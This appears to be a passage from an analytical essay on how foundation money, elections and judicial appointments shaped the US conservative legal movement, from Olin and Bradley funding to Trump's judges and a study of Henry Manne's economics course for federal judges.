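The 12 foundations in Covington's study also supplied only a small part of conservative funding. Their grants to the five conservative groups in her budget comparison came to about $9.6 million a year, roughly an eighth of what those groups took in. The rest came from companies, individuals and other foundations. This partly helps the critics, because a count of foundation grants misses most of the money, but it also makes it less likely that Olin, Bradley and Scaife were directing everything.

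None of these comparisons deals specifically with law. Covington gives no liberal figure to compare with her $27 million, and a fair one would have to include more than grants. Universities pay their law professors mainly out of tuition, endowments and taxes, so the liberal majority on law faculties cost liberal donors almost nothing. Conservatives needed donors partly because liberals already held salaried posts.

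Rich thinks the conservatives' advantage lay in how they spent. In 2000 the progressive Mott Foundation gave slightly more to policy institutes than Bradley did, $7.45 million against $6.53 million. But Bradley gave about $3.8 million of its total as general support, while Mott gave only $460,000. Piereson complained that liberal foundations "flip from project to project". Eight years earlier, Covington had made much the same point in urging liberal foundations to support institutions for the long term. Her study got wide attention, but few funders changed course, as the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy admitted in *Powerless* (2018).

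### Coordination and control

The conservative foundations shared a general strategy. In 1995 Richard Fink, who ran two foundations in the Koch network, described it to other donors as a production line in which scholars supply ideas, think tanks turn them into policies, and activist groups sell the policies to the public. Covington found that the foundations had broadly followed this model for two decades. Michael Joyce of Bradley was on the panel when she presented her findings to the Council on Foundations. *The Plan*, the Philanthropy Roundtable's report of the session, raises the question of whether conservatives had "a strategy or merely a vision".

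The legal movement probably had something in between. Its main donors kept in touch, but they had no central budget and nobody could give them all orders. They did have power over some grantees. In the 1980s Olin and Smith Richardson stopped supporting the American Enterprise Institute because they thought its research was not conservative enough. A think tank that depends on grants has to take such a threat seriously, but Harvard Law School did not have to. The critics are therefore on stronger ground about think tanks than about law and economics at the leading universities.

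### Was the money decisive?

One of the strongest sceptics, William Schambra, is a conservative who had worked for the Bradley Foundation. In *How Effective is Conservative Philanthropy?*, a 2006 talk at Duke University, he argued that foundations on the right had only imitated what Carnegie, Rockefeller and Ford had done for progressives decades earlier. He thought liberalism was in serious trouble by the late 1960s, before most of the conservative organisations existed. The War on Poverty had put untested social science into practice and run into conflict, and the New Left was already attacking government by experts.

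Schambra also thought that business would have paid for the defence of free markets anyway, and that religious leaders would have argued for traditional values. In his view, only the foundations would fund the study of the American founding, which let libertarians and religious conservatives argue from the same texts. No company stood to profit from a seminar on the *Federalist Papers*. If he's right, the critics have explained the part of the movement that least needed the foundations' money.

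Schambra's history explains elections better than it explains the courts. Voters may have lost faith in the Great Society by 1970, but law schools were still hiring liberals in large numbers, and the Supreme Court decided *Roe* in 1973. To win in court, conservatives needed lawyers and arguments of their own. He also had a reason to prefer the explanation that conservatives won because they were right.

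Muehlhauser comes closer to the critics in his study of how fields grow. He suggests that the biggest reason for the success of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics since the 1930s, may be that its policies benefit and flatter rich people and large companies. He warns that the same method might not work as well for ideas without wealthy beneficiaries. This is a worry for AI safety, since the rules its funders want could cost some of the world's richest companies money.

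He makes this point about neoliberalism but not about the conservative legal movement, though law and economics drew on many of the same thinkers and donors. Another of his cases suggests that a field can sometimes succeed without rich beneficiaries. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations were among the early funders of bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine, though it promised them no obvious profit. Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s helped transform medical ethics. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject, and by 1984 about 84 per cent did. But bioethicists took up questions that doctors had largely neglected, whereas the conservative lawyers faced opponents who already dominated the law schools and the bar association.

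### The Seid gift

The sums have since grown much larger. Barre Seid, a Chicago businessman, owned Tripp Lite, which made surge protectors and other electrical equipment. In August 2022 the New York Times, and ProPublica together with The Lever, reported that he had given all his shares in the company to the Marble Freedom Trust, a new nonprofit controlled by Leonard Leo. Leo had been a senior executive of the Federalist Society for many years and had advised Trump on his Supreme Court nominees. In 2021 the power-management company Eaton bought Tripp Lite for $1.65 billion, and the trust kept the proceeds. Because Seid gave the shares away before the sale, he avoided the capital gains tax he would have owed on it.

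Seid's gift was about four times everything the Olin Foundation gave away in its lifetime, before adjusting for inflation. It could have paid for legal work for more than 180 years at the rate Covington's 12 foundations did in the early 1990s. The gift came too late to explain the Supreme Court's conservative majority, since the Senate confirmed Trump's third nominee in October 2020, but it came before *Dobbs* and the movement's other biggest victories. Olin had supported the movement much earlier, paying students' fares to a conference in 1982.

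The old foundations could not lobby, because tax law bars private foundations from doing so, but the trust belongs to a class of nonprofits that may lobby and spend some of their money on elections. In its first reported year it gave $153 million to the Rule of Law Trust, another nonprofit linked to Leo, and about $41 million to DonorsTrust, which passes money to conservative groups on behalf of donors it does not have to name. It gave another $16.5 million to the Concord Fund, formerly the Judicial Crisis Network, which had run advertising campaigns for Trump's Supreme Court nominees. In 2024 Leo told the Financial Times that he planned to spend about $1 billion on challenging liberal dominance in business, news and entertainment.

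Covington could trace the early foundations' money from their tax returns to the law schools and firms that spent it. Seid's money is much harder to trace, because DonorsTrust has to list the groups it supports but not whose money each group received.

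## The political account: elections and voters made the difference

On the political account, patrons supplied trained people and arguments, but the power to use them came from voters, presidents and senators, and that power mattered more. Barre Seid's money, for example, can pay for lawsuits and advertisements but cannot make anyone a judge. The New Deal is a precedent. Ilya Somin notes in his review of *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* that Democrats dominated national politics from 1933 to 1953 and filled the courts with judges who were overwhelmingly hostile to claims of property rights and economic liberty.

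Each party's appointments also seem to explain the Court's turn to the right. When Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* came out in 2008, Republican presidents had appointed seven of the nine justices. Another reviewer of the book concedes that on one level the Court's conservatism looks like a simple result of those appointments, but thinks the full story is far more complicated.

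### Demand and supply

Somin puts Teles's argument in terms of demand and supply. Voters and interest groups demand legal change, while advocates, public-interest law firms and willing judges supply it. Somin stresses that demand does not produce this supply by itself. Anger at liberal judges helped elect Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan. But replacing those judges requires experienced lawyers with the right credentials and firm convictions, and somebody has to start training them decades earlier.

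Jack Balkin of Yale and Sanford Levinson, another law professor, had developed a more political theory, which they called partisan entrenchment. It holds that new judges reflect the balance of political forces when they are appointed, and that over several elections these appointments change constitutional law. In a 2008 blog post, also called *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, Balkin accepted Teles's book as a partial critique of this theory, because a party also needs potential judges who share its aims, lawyers to bring them cases, and a legal profession that will give their arguments a fair hearing.

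If a movement needs both demand and supply, whichever is scarcer at the time limits how far it goes. Conservatives were short of suitable candidates in the 1970s. By about 2005 they had plenty of candidates but lacked vacancies and Senate votes.

### Ten Republican justices and *Roe*

Between 1969 and 1991, Republican presidents filled ten Supreme Court seats in a row, because Jimmy Carter, the only Democratic president in those years, never had a vacancy to fill. After all ten appointments, the Court still recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Three of Nixon's four appointees joined the majority in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, including Lewis Powell, the author of the Chamber of Commerce memorandum. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court kept the core of *Roe* by five votes to four, and Republican presidents had appointed all five justices in the majority. Byron White, the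 only remaining justice appointed by a Democrat, voted to overrule *Roe*.

Republican presidents filled five more seats between 2005 and 2020. Four of those justices voted to overrule *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson* (2022), and the fifth, John Roberts, voted to uphold Mississippi's abortion law without overruling *Roe*. These results are the best evidence for the reply to the political account, which is that winning elections had not been enough before without prepared candidates.

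When Reagan promised in his 1980 campaign to put a woman on the Supreme Court, few conservative women had the usual credentials. He chose Sandra Day O'Connor, a judge on an Arizona state appeals court, who later voted to keep *Roe*. When Trump promised to nominate a woman in 2020, he could choose Amy Coney Barrett, who had clerked for Antonin Scalia, held an Olin Fellowship and sat on a federal appeals court for nearly three years. People in the network the patrons funded had known Barrett for two decades, though the patrons did not create her ability.

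However, comparing the two groups of justices cannot fully separate the effect of better candidates from that of a friendlier Senate, because the two arrived at roughly the same time. Democrats controlled the Senate for eight of the ten earlier confirmations, and Republicans controlled it for all five of the later ones. Nixon chose Harry Blackmun, who wrote *Roe*, only after the Senate had rejected two other nominees.

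### Reagan's professors and Bork's defeat

Reagan appointed several of the movement's own scholars as judges. In 1981 he named Richard Posner, the law and economics scholar, to the federal appeals court in Chicago. He also appointed Ralph Winter of Yale to the appeals court in New York and, in 1985, Frank Easterbrook, another Chicago law professor, to Posner's court. David Bernstein noted on The Volokh Conspiracy that Teles's book contains little if anything about these appointments. The omission makes the patrons look more important than they were. No grant could have given Posner, who as a professor had to persuade judges, the authority to issue rulings that bound every federal trial court in several states.

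Few of Reagan's voters were probably thinking about law and economics. Many of them wanted an end to abortion, yet in 2015 Posner, a Reagan appointee, wrote the opinion that struck down a Wisconsin restriction on abortion clinics. Reagan's lawyers had to choose from the conservative scholars available in 1981, and many of the most distinguished were interested in economics. Voters decided that a conservative would choose the judges, but the state of the movement affected what kind of conservatives were appointed.

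Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court failed in 1987 even though he was a famous antitrust scholar and an appeals judge, and had been the main speaker at the Federalist Society's first conference. Democrats had won back the Senate in November 1986, and civil rights and women's groups campaigned against him across the country. The Senate rejected him by 58 votes to 42. Anthony Kennedy eventually took the seat and in 1992 helped to save *Roe*, which Bork had long said was wrong. If the Senate had confirmed Bork, *Roe* would very likely have fallen thirty years earlier.

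Bork's defeat also made the network more useful. His opponents had used his many articles against him, so presidents learned to prefer nominees who had written less. They then needed people who could vouch for what those nominees believed. Nobody could reliably do that for David Souter, whom George H. W. Bush appointed in 1990, and he often voted with the Court's liberals.

### Miers, Scalia's seat and Trump's list

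George W. Bush tested the network in 2005, when he nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel and friend, to the Supreme Court. She had no real record on constitutional questions, and conservative lawyers objected loudly. City Journal attributes her withdrawal and Samuel Alito's nomination in her place to this pressure. The New York Times article *Trump, Bashing the Federalist Society, Asserts Autonomy on Judge Picks* (Savage, 2025) reports that John Yoo, a conservative law professor who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, still sees the episode as a warning to presidents and thinks Trump risks a similar revolt. Yoo told Savage that the movement's purpose was to stop presidents from using judgeships as patronage.

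Bush backed down partly because conservative columnists, radio hosts and some Republican senators shared the lawyers' objections. The Miers nomination is therefore good evidence that the network could constrain a president when much of his party agreed with it.

The Democrats won the presidency in 2008, and Barack Obama filled two Supreme Court seats in his first two years. The Federalist Society had tens of thousands of members by then but could do little about who was appointed. In *The Failed Conservative Revolution*, the sociologist Fabio Rojas (2009) took Teles's lesson to be that winning elections isn't enough without networks and organisations. He was right, but the Obama years showed that a movement with networks and organisations also has to win elections.

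After Republicans took the Senate in 2014, their leader, Mitch McConnell, blocked many of Obama's judicial nominees for two years, according to CBS News' *Trump's judicial confirmation machine shows signs of slowing compared to first-term boom*. When Scalia died in February 2016, McConnell refused to let the Senate consider anyone Obama chose, and Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, never received a hearing.

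Trump was then running for president, and many conservatives distrusted him. In May he published the names of eleven people he might appoint to Scalia's seat, and in September he added ten more, including Neil Gorsuch. The Heritage Foundation and Leonard Leo of the Federalist Society had helped draw up the lists. Savage describes this as essentially a deal, in which the movement gave Trump its support and he let its members choose his judges. In exit polls, about a fifth of voters called Supreme Court appointments the most important factor in their choice, and Trump won most of those voters.

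The list makes it harder to treat supply and demand as separate explanations. Trump's promise of conservative judges was believable because voters, or the activists and clergy they trusted, knew who had vetted the names. The network thus gave a politician something he could use to win votes. He carried the three decisive states by about 78,000 votes in total, so the list may have made the difference, but so may many other things.

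Trump appointed 234 judges in four years. He had the vacancies because of McConnell. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch only after Republicans abolished the rule that let 41 senators block a Supreme Court nominee. Trump was also lucky that two more Supreme Court seats opened during his term, while none had under Carter.

### Gun rights

*District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), which struck down Washington's handgun ban, is a good test of the political account because a large membership organisation and a few movement lawyers both worked for the result but disagreed about how to get it. The National Rifle Association had about four million members and had spent decades defeating politicians who supported gun control. In 2001 John Ashcroft, Bush's attorney general, wrote to the association endorsing its view that the Second Amendment protects individuals. When the case reached the Supreme Court,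 majorities of both houses of Congress signed a brief against the ban, so the justices who voted to strike it down had broad political support.

But the association did not bring the case, and at first tried to stop it. Clark Neily of the Institute for Justice and Robert Levy of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, planned the lawsuit, and Levy paid for it himself. They hired Alan Gura, a young lawyer in private practice, and looked for plaintiffs whom judges would find sympathetic. One was Dick Heller, a security guard who carried a handgun to protect a federal building but could not keep one at home. The association feared that the case would lose in the Supreme Court and damage gun rights everywhere. It backed a rival lawsuit and tried to merge the two, while its allies in Congress promoted a bill that would have ended the case by repealing the ban.

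The lawyers took a risk and won, five votes to four. But the association's fears had been reasonable, because when Levy's team sued in 2003, O'Connor was still on the Court, and nobody knew how she would vote. By the time the justices heard the case, Bush had won a second term and Alito had replaced her.

The Court's later handling of gun cases favours the political account. After extending *Heller* to the states in 2010, the Court declined to hear most gun cases for over a decade, although the lawyers and their arguments were at least as good as before. It took up the subject in earnest only after Trump's appointees arrived. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), it voted six to three to strike down New York's limits on carrying guns in public. The plaintiff was the National Rifle Association's state affiliate, represented by Paul Clement, who now sits on the Bradley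 Foundation's board.

Foundation money contributed only indirectly to *Heller*. It supported the organisations where Neily and Levy worked and helped pay for conferences where lawyers discussed what the Second Amendment originally meant. As Amanda Hollis-Brusky also found, the network's lawyers were turning a popular belief into a legal rule. Without the voters, they would probably have had neither the majority on the Court nor such a calm public response to the ruling.

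### Abortion

Abortion is a harder case for the view that scholarship moved the law, because good arguments against *Roe* were available from the start. John Hart Ely, a liberal professor who supported legal abortion, published a famous attack on the decision's reasoning in 1973. Opponents of *Roe* could make their central argument without a foundation's help, but they needed five justices who would act on it.

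Mass organisations were mostly responsible for getting sympathetic judges appointed. The National Right to Life Committee built chapters in every state, churches registered voters, and by 1980 the Republican platform called for judges who respected "the sanctity of innocent human life". In 2016 Trump promised to appoint justices who would overturn *Roe*. Activists also persuaded state legislatures to keep passing abortion restrictions, which gave the courts new cases to decide.

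Lawyers chose which abortion restriction to fight over. The Alliance Defending Freedom, formerly the Alliance Defense Fund, helped design Mississippi's 2018 law banning most abortions after 15 weeks. Its money came mainly from religious donors, so Olin and Scaife deserve little credit for its work.

Mississippi's filings show how much depended on the Court's membership. In June 2020, when Ruth Bader Ginsburg was still a justice, the state told the Court that it could uphold the law without overturning *Roe*. Ginsburg died that September, and the Senate confirmed Barrett in October. The following summer Mississippi asked the Court to overrule *Roe*, and in 2022 five justices did so, including all three Trump appointees.

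Teles had suggested that courts might suit libertarians, who want to limit what government does, better than social conservatives, who often want government to do more. In a 2008 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin called this thesis intriguing but thought it needed a more systematic discussion. *Dobbs* counts against it, because the movement won its most famous victory in the field where its scholars and law firms had made the least progress and where it had the most voters.

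But voters had elected Republicans for decades and got justices who upheld *Roe*. The network, unlike the voters, could recommend judges knowing fairly well how they read the Constitution. Alito, Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Barrett had all moved in the Federalist Society's circles for years before they joined the Court.

### Property rights without the voters

Jefferson Decker's history of the Pacific Legal Foundation is the best counterexample to the political account. The foundation's fight with the California Coastal Commission got little attention from voters nationally, who cared more about taxes, race and religion. The foundation did not win over Californians either, and in the 1990s the state's Republican governor signed a bill that gave the commission more power. Yet the foundation won in the Supreme Court in 1987, and its lawyers helped shape the Reagan administration's policies.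 Decker concludes that a group can have weak ties to its supposed allies among the voters and still change policy significantly.

But the group needed voters who cared about other issues. People who chose Reagan for his promises on taxes also got officials and judges who took property rights seriously. An election settles many issues at once, and people with a plan can decide what happens on an obscure one if their side wins. Law and economics probably gained so much in the same way. Experts who gain influence this way depend on a coalition they do not control.

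### Trump turns on the Society

That dependence became obvious in Trump's second term. Leo and Trump had fallen out in 2020. In late May 2025 the US Court of International Trade struck down Trump's tariffs on most imports. In response, Trump attacked the Federalist Society for its "bad advice" on judges and called Leo a "sleazebag" who probably hated America. Leo thanked Trump for transforming the federal courts and said the judiciary was "better than it's ever been in modern history", according to CBS News.

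Trump's complaint was misdirected. One of the trade court's three judges was his own appointee, but that judge had once worked for a Democratic lawmaker and was not a typical Society choice. Leo said that neither he nor the Society had any part in appointments to that court, according to Vernon Reporter's *Trump, frustrated with some judges, lashes out at former ally*.

But members of the movement were heavily involved in the lawsuits. The Liberty Justice Center, a libertarian law firm, represented V.O.S. Selections, a small wine importer. Michael McConnell, who had argued the Virginia students' case against their university thirty years earlier, joined its legal team. Somin also helped litigate the case, as he notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Video of National Constitution Center Conference on "2026 Supreme Court Review"* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation filed briefs at several stages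 and claims the result as a victory, according to its *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). The Cato Institute says its scholars were at the centre of the debate from the start.

Trump had based his tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during an emergency. The challengers argued that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. They also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize executive decisions of vast economic importance. Conservative justices had used the same doctrine against Joe Biden's plan to cancel student debt.

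In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, the tariffs Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Gorsuch and Barrett, two of his own appointees, joined Roberts and the three liberals in the majority, while Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, according to TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*. The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs and imposed replacements under a different law within hours of the ruling, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. In June the Court also held that nearly all children born on American soil are citizens, rejecting Trump's attempt to exclude many of them. The Federalist Society followed its usual practice and announced an event to discuss what would come next (*The Future of Birthright Citizenship*, 2026).

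These rulings show that the movement produced some judges who will rule against the president who appointed them. But Law360's *The Year Donald Trump Won Big At The High Court* describes a term in which the conservative justices largely sided with him on executive power and significantly expanded it. The movement's members also disagreed with one another about the tariffs. The Society could not have spoken for them because it has a rule against taking positions. That rule let it grow so large, but also leaves it unable to threaten to withdraw its support from a president.

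### How Trump chooses judges now

David Warrington, the White House counsel, and his deputy Stephen Kenny run judicial selection in Trump's second term. They take advice from America First Legal, which the Trump aide Stephen Miller founded, and from Mike Davis, a former Senate lawyer and Trump ally. *Trump’s new approach to picking judges*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, adds that Trump now often calls nominees himself, even those for trial courts. At least six of his first nine appeals court nominees had worked for him or his administration.

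Emil Bove, one of Trump's former criminal defence lawyers, was the most disputed nominee. The Senate confirmed him to an appeals court in July 2025. Bove had no deep ties to the movement. As a Justice Department official he had forced out Danielle Sassoon, a Society member and former Scalia clerk, after she refused to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor. Trump wrote that Bove "will never let you down". Ed Whelan, a conservative commentator on judicial nominations, publicly opposed Bove, but unlike the objections to Miers, his did not stop the nomination.

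Trump is still appointing the Society's people. Of the first 36 judges the Senate confirmed in his second term, 29 said they were current or former members. Michael Fragoso, who worked on nominations for McConnell, told Savage that the pool of candidates "is still Federalist Society people". The White House needs young conservative lawyers with good credentials, and it has few other places to find them. Membership now seems close to a minimum requirement, with loyalty to Trump or a clear record on social issues as a further test. Researchers have begun to compare his appointees' votes with those of other Republican presidents' appointees, and Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, find little difference in who wins.

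A network without its own voters can probably constrain a president only while he needs something that only it can provide. In 2016 Trump needed the network's reputation to reassure conservative voters. By 2025 those voters trusted him more than they trusted the Society, and a Republican senator who opposed him risked losing a primary. The network still has one advantage, because judges with life tenure decide when to retire. Whelan said a very conservative appeals judge had told him he would stay on because he feared whom Trump might choose to replace him.

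Republican senators began to resist Trump's judicial nominees more openly only after the November 2026 elections, when the party lost its control of Congress from January. The White House withdrew Lee Rudofsky's nomination to an appeals court because both Arkansas senators opposed it. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, and John Cornyn, who had lost a primary to a challenger Trump supported, also held up nominees. *Trump's judge appointment blitz faces Republican resistance* (2026) presents this mainly as a quarrel over senators' traditional right to help choose judges from their states. A former Trump official complained that the departing senators were standing in the way of "movement conservatives". The resistance came mostly from politicians defending their own powers, two of whom no longer had to face Republican voters. It did not always help the movement.

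On 2 December the Senate confirmed the 300th judge of Trump's two terms (Bublé, 2026, *Trump Reaches 300 Judges As Senate Confirms 2 Nominees*). Whelan expects almost no more confirmations once the Democrats take over with at least 54 seats (CBS News, *Trump's judicial confirmation machine to face resistance in Democratic-controlled Senate*). If Thomas, 78, or Alito, 76, leaves the Court after January, the movement will have dozens of qualified candidates to replace him, but the Democrats will be able to block them all, as McConnell blocked Garland. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, put the chance of confirming a worthy successor to either justice during Trump's term at "Zero" (Kruzel, *Conservative Supreme Court justices in spotlight after Democratic landslide*).

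## Did the programs change how judges decide?

Henry Manne's economics course for federal judges tried to influence how judges think after they are appointed, something voters and senators have little power to do. It is the part of the movement with the best statistical evidence. The main study, *Ideas Have Consequences* by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, was released as a draft in 2017 and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2026.

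There were good reasons to expect no effect. A judge who only applies statutes and precedents should rule the same way before and after a course in economics, and so should a judge who always votes the way his party wants. The course could matter only where the law left judges a choice and they did not just follow their party.

### What the economists measured

Ash, Chen and Naidu used a former director's list of the judges who attended between 1976 and 1998, and took the years of attendance from the center's annual reports. They matched these judges to about 200,000 published decisions of the federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the trial courts between 1992 and 2003.

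They first asked whether judges began to write like economists. The law professor Robert Ellickson had listed eleven terms typical of law and economics, such as "transaction costs". Judges rarely use these exact terms, so counting them would produce mostly zeros. The economists instead used software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, and scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to Ellickson's terms.

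They then looked at votes against the federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which early law and economics scholars had often criticised. In a 1993 case, for example, the EPA wanted local companies to pay for a new water supply after groundwater contamination. Judge Grady Jolly, who had taken Manne's course, rejected the agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious". About 5 per cent of the appeals decisions had already been hand-coded as liberal or conservative.

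For the trial courts, the main measure was whether a convicted defendant went to prison at all, because sentencing guidelines in those years gave judges little freedom over sentence length.

### An invented example of the method

Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Baker sit on the same appeals court. Adams takes the course at the start of 1980 and Baker in 1987. From 1977 to 1979, Adams votes against federal agencies in 40 per cent of cases and Baker in 50 per cent. From 1980 to 1982, Adams does so in 58 per cent and Baker in 54 per cent.

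Adams's rate rose by 18 points, but the course may not have caused all of that increase. Baker's rate rose by 4 points without the course, perhaps because a new Supreme Court ruling had weakened the agencies. Subtracting Baker's 4 points from Adams's 18 gives an estimated effect of 14 points. Adams's lower starting rate doesn't matter, because the method compares each judge with his own past.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. The study applies it to many judges at once with an equation that is, in simplified form,

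*Y* = *a* + *b* + *γT* + *e*

*Y* is a judge's vote in a case, *a* is that judge's usual tendency, and *b* is the tendency of the whole court in that year. *T* is 1 if the judge has already taken the course and 0 if not, and *e* covers everything else. The estimate of interest is *γ*, which is 14 points in the example.

The subtraction works only if Adams and Baker would have changed by the same amount without the course. If Adams could choose his cases, he might pick ones after the course in which an agency had clearly overreached, and his votes would change even if his views had not. Appeals courts mostly prevent this by assigning judges to cases more or less at random, and attendees did not sit on more economics cases after the course. Levy and Chilton found signs of non-random assignment in four appeals courts, but the main results hold when the economists leave those courts out.

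Adams might also have applied because he was already losing patience with the agencies. First-come admission reduces this problem. Until the late 1980s, a judge who applied late often had to wait for another session, so whether Adams or Baker went first could depend on who returned the form sooner. Among judges who attended, neither the party of the president who appointed them nor their earlier votes predicted the year they went, though older judges tended to go earlier. First-come admission is still weaker than a lottery, because a judge who had suddenly become enthusiastic about free markets might apply more quickly.

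The study's main comparisons leave out judges who never attended, because they differed from attendees even before the course. Future attendees already used more economic language than those judges but voted against the agencies about 4 points less often. However, every judge in the comparison group eventually takes the course, so the method is best at measuring effects over the first few years.

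### How much the judges changed

The table shows the estimates for judges who attended. The "first years" column covers up to six years before and after the course for appeals judges, and up to five for trial judges. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors, which are roughly the ranges of effects compatible with the data.

| Outcome | First years | Whole career | Counting every case equally | Including judges who never attended |
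|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language (standard deviations) | 0.36 (0.10 to 0.61) | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.27) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies (points) | 16 (3 to 29) | 17 (8 to 27) | −1 (−6 to 4) | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Conservative votes in economics cases (points) | 30 (5 to 56) | 5 (−9 to 19) | 23 (0 to 45) | −5 (−15 to 5) |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison (points) | 6 (1 to 12) | 5 (1 to 9) | 7 (3 to 10) | 4 (1 to 8) |

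In the first years after the course, a judge who would have voted against an agency in 50 of 100 cases did so in about 66. Trial judges sent about six more of every hundred convicted defendants to prison. Sentences also became about 20 per cent longer, though the estimate ranges from roughly zero to 43 per cent.

The judges began using more words for ideas such as costs and incentives, but they did not use more statistical terms, and their opinions did not come to resemble law journal articles. The change in language was larger before 1987, when these ideas were less familiar in the courts, and it disappears over a whole career. Perhaps the attendees went back to their old habits, or the other judges began using the same language.

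### Reasons for doubt

The two right-hand columns of the table show how much the results depend on method. The main analysis gives each judge equal weight in each year, so a judge who cast one vote in an agency case counts as much as a colleague who cast ten. When every vote counts equally, the effect on agency votes disappears. Ash, Chen and Naidu explain this partly by the early years, when the courts had fewer cases and the course had more effect. Their explanation is reasonable, but the average agency case still shows no change. The agency result holds when they add judges who never attended, unlike the results for language and for conservative votes in economics cases.

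The agency votes have two other problems. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to turn against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. This trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend over time, but the economists concede that they cannot rule out that some judges enrolled because their views were already changing. The average rate of votes against these agencies, given in the appendix, is also surprisingly high, at 87 per cent, for courts that often deferred to them. A judge who started at that rate could rise by only 13 points. The weighting and the comparison with other judges can still produce an estimate of 16 points, but it is hard to take the size of the effect literally.

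The prison result looks the sturdiest, since it stays positive in all 24 versions the economists tried. But the sentencing records begin in 1992, after the years when the course regularly turned applicants away, so first-come admission does much less to support this result than the others. The prison result also fails a statistical test that allows for the possibility that the judges' sentencing was already changing at an uneven pace.

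Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that the course changed some judges' decisions, and fairly uncertain by how much.

### Was it the economics or the teachers?

*Ideas Have Consequences* argues that economics was unusually good at persuading judges because it offered one way of thinking about every kind of dispute they handle. Judges would have seen through a course that simply told them to favour business. Professors with reputations to protect had to follow their analysis wherever it led, which made them more believable even to judges who knew their politics. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought all the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". He still credited Manne with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain.

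But conservatives taught the lessons that mattered most for policy. George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that Manne limited the liberal economists to topics unfamiliar to them. A former director remembered that Paul Samuelson usually talked about personal investing, and that Orley Ashenfelter, another economist, talked about using the weather to predict wine prices.

Armen Alchian, a free-market economist, told one class that he would not release a magic capsule that could clean the air of Los Angeles, because poor Black tenants who were used to the smog would then have to pay higher rents. Rents probably would rise, but economics textbooks also describe pollution as a cost that factories impose on their neighbours, and a liberal economist could have used that idea to defend the Environmental Protection Agency. The economics was standard, but the choice of examples slanted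 it against regulation.

The effect on prison sentences shows how hard it is to separate the two. Criminal law was not a main topic of the course. Gary Becker, a Chicago economist, had argued that a penalty deters people only if its size, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what they stand to gain. If a thief can steal $1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten, the penalty has to be worse for him than losing $10,000. This could lead a judge towards harsher sentences, but prison is expensive and stops people from working, so an economist could also argue for shorter sentences or fines. The judges gave harsher sentences, though the theory did not require it.

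The economists also found that the increase was smaller for drug crimes (5 points) than for other crimes (8 points). They connect this with Milton Friedman, who always began his lectures with the case for legalising drugs. If they are right, judges picked up a teacher's opinions along with his methods. But the evidence is thin. The estimate for drug crimes is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the true effects could easily be the same size.

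Part of the measured effect may come from years of contact after the basic course. Judges who had taken it could go on to advanced courses, and the center mailed them reading material and invited them to other events. Too few judges took each advanced course for the economists to study those courses separately. Among Republican appointees, attendees were also about 9 percentage points more likely than comparable judges to join the Federalist Society. This is not a before-and-after comparison, and the same judges may have liked both the course and the society.

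To separate the effect of the economics from the effect of who taught it, somebody would need to compare Manne's course with one of the same length designed by liberal economists. Naidu told The Intercept, in *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*, that law and economics as taught in 2018 would have given judges a different view of policy. That seems likely, given how the field has changed since the 1970s. There is also some evidence that technical training can change other officials' decisions. Azgad-Tromer and Talley found that utility regulators set prices more in line with standard finance theory after a course in finance.

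### How the claims shrank

Much of what people repeat about the course comes from early drafts, which made bolder claims. The June 2017 draft of *Ideas Have Consequences* reported that attendance predicted judges' decisions better than political party did, and that judges picked up economic language from colleagues who had taken the course. In 2018, The Intercept described a newer draft that attributed 28 to 42 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism to the course.

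| Claim | Drafts of 2017 and 2018 | Abstract of 2022 | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rise in judicial conservatism | 28–42 per cent | Not mentioned | About 10 per cent |
| Votes against agencies | Up about 5 points | Up | Up about 16 points |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | A main finding | A main finding | A secondary result from a small sample |
| Antitrust | More conservative rulings | Laxer enforcement | Mostly no clear effect |
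| Colleagues who did not attend | Wrote more like economists | Not mentioned | Little evidence of any change |
| Sentences after 2005 | 20 per cent longer | Not mentioned separately | Dropped; the data end in 2003 |
| Racial gaps in sentencing | Wider among attendees | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Course compared with party | Course predicts rulings better | Not mentioned | Dropped |

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave trial judges much more freedom. If the course had made judges harsher, the sentencing gap between those who took it and those who didn't should have grown once judges had that freedom, and the early drafts reported that it did. The published version doesn't cover the years after the ruling, so it neither confirms nor withdraws that finding.

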